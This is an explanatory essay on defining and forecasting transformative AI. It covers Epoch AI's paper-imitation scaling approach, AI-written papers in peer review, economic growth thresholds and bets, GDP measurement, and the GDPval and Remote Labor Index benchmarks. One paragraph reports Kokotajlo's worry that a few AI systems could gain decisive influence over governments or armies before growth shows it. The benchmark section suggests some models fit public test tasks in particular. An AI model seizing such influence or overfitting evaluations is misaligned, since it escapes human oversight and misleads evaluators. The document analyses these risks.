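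Epoch AI assumes the average scientific paper has 8.4 pages of 500 words, which comes to 5,600 tokens. For a judge to need that many tokens, the excess loss has to fall to 53 × 1.76 / 5,600, or about 0.017, which is 15 times lower than Chinchilla's. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The combination that reaches this loss with the least compute has about 8 × 10^13 parameters and 4 × 10^16 tokens, which is far more text than the public internet holds. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, 35 million times what Chinchilla used.

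Epoch AI's page gives A as 306 instead of 406, apparently by mistake, but this lowers the answer only to about 9 × 10^30 FLOP. More seriously, the original constants fit DeepMind's own results badly. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted the formula. They found that uncertainty ranges as narrow as the original ones would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. Their refitted constants, which Convergence Analysis lists as A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, reduce the requirement for one paper to about 10^29 FLOP.

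Developers may already have close to that. If training has become six times more efficient each year since 2022, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then a 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to a 2022 model trained with about 10^29 FLOP. Experts may still be able to recognise the model's papers, though, because much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model both more competent and easier to recognise.

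### A worse judge makes the task easier

The required computation rises with roughly the 6.5th power of k/s. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) turns this into a rule of thumb that a model needs 100 times the computation to last twice as long before a judge identifies it. A larger slowdown reduces the required computation just as steeply, so a small change in the judge greatly changes how much is needed.

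| Slowdown | Tokens needed to identify Chinchilla | FLOP for one paper, original constants | FLOP for one paper, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 7 | 4 × 10^42 | 10^39 |
| 5 | 36 | 10^38 | 10^35 |
| 14 | 100 | 10^35 | 10^32 |
| 53 | 380 | 2 × 10^31 | 10^29 |
| 290 | 2,100 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 |

The median of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, who put the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

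Liu made a rough estimate from an online game called "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had talked to a person or a program. They were right 60–70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with what an ideal judge could learn from the same number of GPT-4's tokens and got a slowdown between 5 and 14. The game used several models and casual conversation, so the estimate may not apply to experts reading papers. But an expert with time to think seems more likely to judge better than those players than to judge much worse, and a better judge would make the requirement far higher than 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

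Using a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that training a model to write convincing papers would cost about 200 years of world output, and concluded that the first artificial general intelligence almost certainly wouldn't be a scaled-up text predictor.

To measure the slowdown directly, Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say quickly and accurately when they are 90% sure whether a model wrote it. Liu points out that the ideal judge's score would be hard to calculate, because nobody knows the exact probability that a human would write a given phrase. Liu would instead ask people to tell two language models apart, since the probabilities are known for both.

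In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere doubts that a constant slowdown describes people at all, because judges who knew they were reacting too slowly could react more strongly. Sempere thinks human judges are more likely to mistakenly treat some evidence for one answer as evidence for the other.

Sempere also has doubts about how the approach treats models that are nearly perfect but occasionally produce something no human would. Suppose a model's papers differ from human ones only in that the model invents a reference once every 10,000 tokens. This adds 0.0001 to the loss per token, so the formula predicts that a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 930,000 tokens to tell them from human papers. A judge who looked up every reference would find an invented one after 10,000 tokens on average, or about two papers. People can notice some kinds of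 mistakes much faster than they notice subtle statistical differences.

### From a threshold to a date

For its forecast, Epoch AI polled its staff on how long a model would have to fool a judge, instead of assuming that exactly one paper was enough. The poll gave an 80% range for k of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers. Fooling a judge for that long requires about 10^35 FLOP, assuming a slowdown of 53 and the original constants.

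Epoch AI then made two adjustments. The first shifts probability away from low compute requirements, because models trained with about 10^25 FLOP had not transformed the economy. The second allows for the requirement being an upper bound. It multiplies the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in powers of ten, by 5/7. This fraction is a judgment, and it reduces a requirement of 10^35 FLOP about a thousandfold, to about 10^32 FLOP.

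The rest of the model projects how much developers will spend on training, how fast chips will improve and how much more efficient training methods will become. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the available computation exceeds the requirement. This gives a 57% probability of arrival by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of trends, not its overall view.

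Other versions of the same model gave later dates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036, and Convergence Analysis reports 2033. Convergence Analysis's median moved from 2033 to 2057 when the range for k was multiplied by ten, and from 2033 to 2076 with a slowdown between 2 and 5. In a separate version of the calculation, the refitted constants moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

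Replacing "automate science" with a test on papers therefore defines the task much more exactly, but it does not make its date much more certain. The judge and the length were chosen from a poll, and the mathematics is precise only once those choices are made.

### The missing link to growth

Epoch AI also defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. It argues that automating paper-writing would cause such a change in only one footnote, where it says that automating tasks like scientific research cheaply would likely accelerate growth significantly. It doesn't specify by what multiple growth would increase or from which baseline year. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch AI considers automating science the most likely way for software alone to be transformative, and writing papers the hardest part of science to automate.

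World economic growth is only an input to the model. The model assumes that the world economy grows by about 1.9% a year, and includes this figure because the size of the economy limits how much anyone can spend on training. It does not calculate how growth would change once AI starts producing papers. If slow experiments or a shortage of laboratories hold research back, an AI could pass the test without raising growth tenfold.

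Forecasters who accept many of the inputs may still reject the conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put estimates from a forecasting tournament into the model. Using inputs from superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. Using the experts' inputs, the model gave 65%, while the experts' direct answer was 16%. These forecasters may doubt that passing the test would transform the economy, or they may distrust long extrapolations, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

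### What a judge can't see in a paper

A chemistry paper reports what happened in a laboratory, and a model trained only on other papers has no data from that laboratory. It could still generate plausible results, and a judge who sees only the text might be unable to tell them from real measurements. The made-up results would be useless to anyone trying to build on them.

When introducing the method online, Barnett argued that high-quality papers free of fraud presumably come from a process that does every essential step of research properly. That is reasonable if the judge can detect fraud. Barnett and Besiroglu allow a judge with tools and unlimited time, who could repeat the experiment. But then testing the model takes as much work as doing the research, and we can no longer use the formula to work out how much training the model needs, because the model's excess loss measures how well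 it predicts text, not whether its results are true. When a reader objected that most science requires looking at the world, Barnett agreed, and called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow once models could reason reliably at length.

A 4,200-word paper also takes only about twenty minutes to read, although the research behind it may have taken two years. If a model has to learn from the outcomes of whole projects, the effective horizon length is much longer than the paper.

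The test could also fail to detect that a model never makes the discoveries that matter most for growth, because those discoveries are rare. Suppose that one human paper in a thousand contains an important discovery, and that a model imitates the other 999 perfectly but never makes a discovery. A judge could identify the model only by the absence of important discoveries, and would have to read about 2,200 papers without finding one to be 90% sure that a machine had written them. The top of Epoch AI's range for k is about 40 papers, so the model would easily pass the test while contributing almost nothing to growth.

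Critics also argue that an important new paper goes beyond everything in the training data, so a model trained to match old papers may learn only to restate what people already know. Sempere similarly wonders whether the mathematics applies to texts that contain new discoveries. The mathematics treats language as ergodic, which roughly means that one long enough sample shows all its patterns. Barnett answered that language models already write poems that nobody has written before, so imitation seems to teach them the skill behind the texts and not only the texts. This is probably right for many skills, but a new poem is easier to produce than a new result in physics because a poem doesn't have to be correct.

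The scaling law also may not apply to science, since DeepMind measured it on general internet text. Scientific papers may have a different unpredictable part E and different exponents, and a small error in an exponent has a large effect over many powers of ten. Epoch AI expects a similar relationship to hold, and its staff considered the difference when they chose their wide ranges for k and the slowdown. Barnett said he would prefer a scaling law for scientific text but had no data for one.

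### AI-written papers in peer review

Liu suggested using peer review as the test, so that a model would meet the standard when reviewers accepted its papers. Anyone could check this without estimating a slowdown. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, also calls blind peer review the "Turing Test" of science, and has tried using it this way.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the company's system and reports the first such acceptance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The system combines existing language models with software that lets them propose ideas, search the literature, run computer experiments and write up the results. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones.

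One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

People chose the most promising output at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. The workshop also accepted about 70% of submissions, so one acceptance in three is no evidence that the system matched human authors. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none of the three would be accepted about 22% of the time. The researchers judged that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

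Other systems soon had similar results. R&D World reports that another ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a paper by Carl, a system from the start-up Autoscience. In 2025, the start-up Intology announced that the main conference of ACL, the leading venue for research on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Getting into a main conference like this is considerably harder than getting into a workshop, since such conferences accept only about a fifth of submissions.

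These results came far earlier than Liu's estimate of 200 years of world output would suggest, partly because the requirement is an upper bound. The systems ran code and revised their work after seeing the results, so they didn't need to produce a perfect imitation in one attempt. Reviewers are also much weaker judges than the method assumes. They decide whether a paper is good enough to accept, and a paper can be good enough even if a machine obviously wrote it. They also often disagree. Yamada and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that other reviewers accepted.

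Checks for particular mistakes can be stricter. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes a test that a journalist arranged with the journal *IEEE Access*. The journalist used free chatbots to write an optics paper about a study that never took place. One checking program flagged 12 invented references, and another couldn't verify 24. For a second paper, an automated research system called FARS ran real computational experiments. The editor found no invented references in it, but objected to its many citations of papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, and noticed meaningless figure labels that the checking programs had missed. Neither paper reached the reviewers.

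Sempere worried about this kind of rare but obvious mistake. Developers can also remove such mistakes once they know about them. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system on 107 research problems from recent papers, and the system beat the best human result on 86. In an audit of the resulting papers, the code reproduced the reported numbers and all 1,814 references were real. This is good evidence that AI can improve on published work as well as restate it. But each problem came with an existing result to beat, and most scientific questions don't provide such a target.

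Two automated reviewers rated the ScientistTwo papers above the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. One was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this reviewer can't be trusted on its own. When reviewers in that study also examined the material behind the papers, they found three kinds of failure.

Automated reviewers may still become better judges than people. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and human experts reviewed the same 124 papers. Three former journal editors, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred Claude's in 26 of 30 choices. Since k-performance depends on the judge, a standard that relies on the best available judge gets harder to meet as AI improves, even if the papers stay the same.

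A paper used to be fairly good evidence that its authors had done some research and understood it, because it was difficult to write one without doing both. That is now less true. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel reports that a coding agent produced a plausible submission in a few hours when given a few papers to start from and a general outline of the research process. NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026.

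机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that Nihar Shah, an editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, asked to discuss ten submissions with their authors. Seven meetings took place, and in three of them the authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own paper, such as what problem it addressed or what a symbol meant. All ten submissions were already due for rejection, so they don't show how common this is. But a judge who can question the authors learns things that aren't clear from the text alone.

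More papers also don't necessarily mean more progress. *How AI could slow scientific progress* calls the gap between the two the production-progress paradox, and warns that science as a whole may not benefit even if individual scientists do. If AI produced ten times as many papers that reviewers would accept, readers would have to search through ten times as many to find the useful ones, and economic growth would speed up only if the useful papers led to better products or cheaper ways of making them.

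## Growth thresholds in forecasting questions and economics papers

Most forecasting questions about transformative AI specify an amount of economic growth that statistical agencies could report, regardless of which program causes it. Tests based on scientific papers instead specify what a program must do, without specifying its effect on growth.

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, ten times the usual rate. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States would have taken seven years instead of seventy. Cotra's threshold for transformative AI is similar, at 20–30%, but she assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. Davidson leaves out that assumption and describes Cotra's transformative AI as AI that "drives" growth to that level, so under this description the explosive growth has to happen.

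Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has several growth questions. One, listed beside *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), concerns the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Another, *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), has a much lower threshold but averages growth over ten years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest with 169 forecasters, used a threshold of 115% of the highest output in any earlier year, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

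Some economists define transformative AI by productivity growth rather than output growth. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the most exact rules. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have bet $60,000 that US output per person will rise at least 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person have bet $240,000 that it won't.

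| Definition or question | Quantity | Multiple of usual growth | Baseline | Duration | Observed or hypothetical | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (2020 definition) | World output | 10 | Growth of 2–3% a year | Not stated | Hypothetical | Someone estimates growth under full profitable use |
| Explosive growth | World output | 10 | Growth of 3% a year | Not stated | Observed | Published growth reaches 30% |
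| 130% question | World output | About 10 | Highest earlier year | One year | Observed | Output exceeds 130% of that level |
| Tournament question | World output | About 5 | Highest earlier year | One year | Observed | Output exceeds 115% of that level |
| 6% question | World output | About 2 | None (fixed rate) | Ten years | Observed | Average growth exceeds 6% |
| Productivity definition | TFP | 3 to 5 | Historical average | Not stated | Observed, with AI as the cause | Published TFP, plus a judgment about the cause |
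| US growth bet | US output per person | About 7 | Highest quarter at least a year earlier | One year | Observed | Official figure is at least 15% above that level |

### Turning a multiple into a rule

The questions about output replace the multiple with a fixed percentage, which avoids the moving baseline that causes trouble for the 2020 definition.

Most of the forecasting questions also compare output with its earlier peak instead of with the year before, so recovery from a recession doesn't count toward the threshold. World output rose by 6.5% in 2021, but it had fallen in 2020, so it was only 3.5% above its 2019 peak. A question about 6% growth in a single year would have resolved as "yes" because of the recovery from the pandemic.

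Whether growth meets a threshold can depend on the length of the period measured. If world output grew by 30% in one year and by 3% in each of the other nine, it would pass the 130% test, but its average growth over the decade would be 5.4%, too low for the 6% question. Steady growth of 7% a year would be enough for the 6% question but far too low for the 130% test.

The US growth bet shows how much detail a working rule needs. The population count includes only humans, in case statisticians start counting AI systems. If a first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the official third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the Bureau of Economic Analysis stops publishing the figure, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome. But none of the conditions for winning mentions AI, so the fast-growth side would also win if cheap fusion power caused the growth.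 A developer couldn't learn from these rules what to train a model to do.

The productivity definition is harder to apply. "At least three to five times" is a range, so it's unclear whether growth at four times the historical average is enough. That average also depends on the period. US TFP grew by around 2% a year after the Second World War, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives a 2025 baseline of 1%. The threshold could therefore be anything from 3% to 10% a year.

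If capital grows as fast as output and earns 30% of income, and the workforce stays the same size, output growth is this TFP growth divided by 0.7, which gives a range of 4% to 14%. The top of the range is well below Cotra's threshold. In a 2024 draft of the research agenda, Korinek and the same co-authors listed 30% output growth as one proposal among several, and thought that no single indicator would necessarily have a sharp boundary.

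### Growth that happens and growth that would happen

Anyone can check whether growth has reached an observed threshold, but a war, a financial crisis or restrictive laws could keep growth low for years after developers had built suitable AI. A hypothetical threshold depends only on what the AI can do, but nobody can observe how fast an economy would have grown if everyone had used the software.

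Some firms adopt software long before others, which provides some indirect evidence, but that evidence is hard to extrapolate to the whole economy. A firm that doubles its sales with AI may be taking customers from its competitors, and an industry that becomes ten times as productive may have to wait for suppliers that haven't changed.

Suppose a company finishes a program in 2031 that can do almost everything people do at a computer. If people used it wherever it was profitable, the world economy would grow by 25% a year. The United States allows nearly all uses, and in 2032 its output grows by 17% and its population by 0.5%. Other countries restrict it, and their output grows by 3%. The United States produces about 15% of the world's output at comparable prices, so world output grows by 0.15 × 17 + 0.85 × 3, or 5.1%.

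For the productivity definition, suppose also that the US capital stock, including the computers that run the program, grows by 20% and earns 60% of income, and that the workforce grows by 0.5%. TFP growth is then 17 − 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 4.8%.

| Threshold | Figure in the example | Does the program pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 definition: world growth of 20–30% under full profitable use | 25% | Yes |
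| Explosive growth: 30% world growth | 5.1% | No |
| Tournament question: 15% world growth | 5.1% | No |
| US growth bet: 15% per person | 16.4% | Yes |
| Three times historical TFP growth, if the average is 1% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Three times historical TFP growth, if the average is 2% | 4.8% | No |

The productivity result is especially sensitive to capital's share of income. If capital earned 80% of income instead of 60%, TFP growth would be 0.9%, slightly below the 2025 baseline, even though US output would be growing about eight times as fast as usual. The world figure also depends on how statisticians combine countries' output. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of world output, which would make world growth 6.6%.

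Whether growth is measured in total output or output per person can also matter. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe three possible paths for the US economy without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, which they call transformative, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. If the population grew by 0.5%, output per person would rise by 14.4%, and MacAskill's side would not yet have won.

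Some questions separate the technology from its effects by having forecasters assume that human-level AI has arrived and predict the growth that follows. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) was about 9.5%, with a one-in-four chance of more than 23%. The two forecasts are compatible if growth takes more than five years to build up. Such forecasts estimate the link between AI and growth needed to define a transformative task, but someone has to decide when human-level AI has arrived, so the task is still hard to specify.

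Economists also define transformative AI by what it would do if adopted, without specifying a growth rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and so would fully automate human labour "if implemented". Testers could check whether an AI meets this definition one task at a time, before anyone adopts it, but they would need a separate economic argument to infer a growth rate from the results.

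A question can also depend on a figure that nobody publishes. Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, quotes a Metaculus question on whether a single AI system will account for more than half of world output within five years of the first transformative AI, which the question defines by growth of 20–30%. National accounts don't attribute output to particular AI systems. Pfau guesses that about a third of the AI questions on Metaculus are ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than 10%.

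### How the wording moves the forecast

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, with its default settings, gave a median of 2029 for when developers could afford enough computation to train a model that imitates scientific papers. Matthew Barnett, who helped devise the method, gave a median of around 2045 for a different milestone, transformative AI under Cotra's definition, with its tenfold growth. He gave that date on 25 December 2025 in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

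The sixteen-year gap is partly due to method and timing, because the first date is the output of a model and the second is one person's overall judgment, made more than two years later. The wording also matters, because the two dates refer to different events. Someone might train an AI model that can write convincing papers long before anyone has one that could make the world economy grow by 20–30%.

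The comment was part of a dispute over whether the 2020 forecast had been badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had said it put artificial general intelligence (AGI) thirty years away. Barnett answered that Cotra had been forecasting something far more extreme, for which a median of about 2050 was still reasonable. The two could agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about her forecast, because they have different events in mind.

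Hadshar reports a similar gap among people who answered both questions. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The median for transformative AI, which the survey defined by the 115% threshold, was 3.75%. Superforecasters apparently thought that even AI able to replace all human labour would probably not produce 15% growth by then.

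When Hadshar put the superforecasters' estimates of computing costs, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model, the result was a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about nine times the probability they gave when asked directly. Different definitions could explain part of this gap, since the model estimates when developers could train a suitable system, while the survey question required the growth to appear in published figures. Hadshar also thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions.

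Forecasters can give inconsistent answers even when the threshold is the same. The tournament also asked whether world output would ever exceed 115% of its earlier peak by 2100, without calling this transformative AI. The superforecasters' median was 3%, lower than their 3.75% for 2070. The experts gave 10% for 2100 and 16% for 2070. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. The label may have made people think of AI's abilities instead of growth statistics, or they may not have compared their answers.

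The difference between observed and hypothetical growth also affects what a growth forecast implies about an AI forecast. Davidson asked whether economics gave a reason to dismiss Cotra's probability of about 80% for transformative AI by 2100. He reasoned that if growth were nearly certain to stay at 3% until then, this would rule out transformative AI. That follows if the definition requires the AI to actually cause the growth. Under Cotra's wording, transformative AI could exist while growth stayed at 3%, because governments or habit could keep people from using most of the AI.

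### Comparing like with like

Two forecasts that use the 130% rule offer the clearest comparison, and they agreed closely. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of January 2055 and a 25% chance that the threshold would be reached by December 2035. In May 2025, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, stood at 25% for the years before 2035.

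In June 2025, the median forecast for the Metaculus question on 6% average growth was December 2052. The median for the question on 130% growth was nearly the same, although 6% is a far lower threshold. Different people answered the two questions, and only 36 answered the one about 6%. But the similar dates make sense if forecasters expect growth either to stay near 3% or to accelerate enormously, with little chance of settling in between.

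Other published dates aren't directly comparable. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a threshold for ability that doesn't require any economic growth. The Metaculus question *Transformative AI Date*, by Aldred and Barnett (2023), had a median of May 2040 in February 2026. Comparing that date with January 2055 requires checking both questions' resolution criteria, not just their titles.

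The newest forecast with an exact threshold is the US growth bet of August 2026. MacAskill's side, which bets on fast growth, risks 1 dollar to win 4, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. It presumably believes the chance is higher, and Moll's side presumably believes it is lower. MacAskill's side may need an estimate well above 20% for the bet to be attractive, because it would collect its winnings in a world where most people were much richer and an extra dollar mattered less. The 20% isn't comparable with the 25% for world growth, since the bet requires half as much growth, in one country, two years sooner.

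*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the institute's summary, asked different groups to forecast growth in the same scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. The scenario describes only what AI can do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or social norms could delay its use. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 3.5%, while AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

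Neither figure is close to 15%, let alone 30%. The economists' 80% interval for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they also expected TFP growth of 2.5% if AI beats people at most tasks, which is still less than three times the 2025 baseline of 1%.

Their reasons were that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Some of these reasons concern slow adoption, and others what the technology could achieve even with full adoption. A forecast of observed growth combines the two, so an economist who answered 3.5% might still accept that the AI in the scenario meets Cotra's definition.

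Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

### What GDP measures

All these thresholds assume that a transformation would appear in economic statistics. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's work, Korinek doubts this because economists designed GDP to measure production for human beings. GDP counts what people consume and the capital goods, such as machines, that help produce it. Much of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate input and doesn't add to GDP. If AI systems bid up the price of energy, human GDP could even fall.

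Korinek imagines two islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs whose technology improves twofold every year. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy AI services in return. If those services make up 2% of what the humans buy, and the quantity doubles each year, they add only about two percentage points to human growth. The AI island's economy almost doubles every year, but the humans' statistics don't include it. Korinek considers it one of the central possibilities that AI will progress rapidly while the human economy stagnates.

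The separation is less complete in practice, because data centres count as investment, which is part of GDP. If the AI economy grew by building more and more data centres and power stations, GDP would rise too, even if people consumed little of what the computers produced.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who found that GDP misses free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services. Falling prices also make the growth rate depend on which year's prices statisticians use to calculate it.

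Suppose that people buy 10 units of AI services and 90 units of everything else, all at 1 dollar each. A year later, AI services cost 10 cents, and people buy 100 units of them and 93 of everything else. At the old prices, output rises from 100 to 193 dollars, or by 93%. At the new prices, it rises from 91 to 103 dollars, or by 13%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis takes the geometric mean of two such growth ratios, here 1.93 and 1.13, which gives growth of 48%. The same change could therefore easily pass a 30% threshold or miss a 15% one, depending on which prices are used. If AI services became free, growth at the new prices would be only 3.3%, however much people used them.

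The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to growth thresholds for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that people trying to reduce AI risk should care most about the point of no return, which could come before growth accelerates. A few AI systems might gain decisive influence over governments or armies while most businesses still worked as before, and anyone who had planned around a date for 30% growth would be too late.

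In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that economic growth would accelerate before the most dangerous AI systems arrived, because slightly weaker systems would already be very useful and businesses would adopt them. He expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a four-year doubling before 2050 at 43%.

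Which of them is right depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI compared with how quickly developers improve it. If a new generation of systems arrives every few months and firms take years to reorganise, the most capable systems could be several generations ahead of those that affect GDP. Cotra's hypothetical threshold partly addresses Kokotajlo's objection, since it doesn't depend on firms having adopted the software, but it can't be checked against the published statistics that made growth attractive as a measure.

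### Growth in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). That is about 1.1% over the three months. To meet the US growth bet's terms, output per person would have to grow by about 3.6% a quarter for four consecutive quarters. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026).

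*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recounts an older bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson bet that US productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth of 2.1% is above that rate, but the bet depends on the average for the whole period. At 1.8% a year, output per hour would rise by about 19% over the period, while MacAskill needs output per person to rise by 15% in a single year.

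The third-quarter figures don't show how much AI contributed. According to Axios, the November estimate was higher than the previous one because of consumer spending and business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the programs running in it never make anyone more productive. The figures also cover only the US, while the world economy is still growing by about 3% a year.

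US growth is far below any of the thresholds for explosive growth. This doesn't settle whether existing AI would meet the 2020 definition, because firms are still far from using it everywhere it would be profitable. Slow growth is still some evidence that it wouldn't, since firms have a strong incentive to adopt software that would greatly increase their profits. The longer a system is cheaply and legally available without growth rising, the less likely it is that full use would raise growth tenfold. A few months of ordinary growth after a release is weak evidence, and ten years would be much stronger.

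## Benchmarks built from paid work

Some researchers avoid waiting for growth figures by testing models on tasks that somebody already pays for and that people can score. They can score a model within weeks of its release, but it is then difficult to work out what the score implies for growth.

### GDPval: office work judged blind

OpenAI's GDPval is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the highest-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, using a language model to classify tasks as digital or not. The 44 occupations together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. Each task consists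 of a request, usually some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional delivered.

To score a model, other experts from the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes them over an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judge the model's work to be at least as good as the human's. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%.

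That score is closer to human level than it looks. A model exactly as good as the experts would win half of its comparisons if there were no ties, and would score somewhat above 50% with ties counted. A score of 100% would mean that no expert's work ever beat the model's, which may be impossible for any model because the judges agree with one another only 71% of the time.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had risen to 74% by February 2026. More recent models score even higher on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, but their results were very different when Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks from professional work, tested them on its own extended version.

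| Model | Score on the public tasks | Score on the extended version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27 |

The model with the lowest score on the public tasks has the highest score on the new ones. If the new tasks were simply harder, the scores of all five models should fall by roughly the same amount. Some models have probably become better at the public tasks in particular, for which OpenAI also offers an automatic grader.

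### The Remote Labor Index: complete freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought old projects from them for an average of $41 each, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

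The benchmark excludes physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes tutoring and project management, because they involve dealing with a client or a team. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans towards design, video, audio and architecture.

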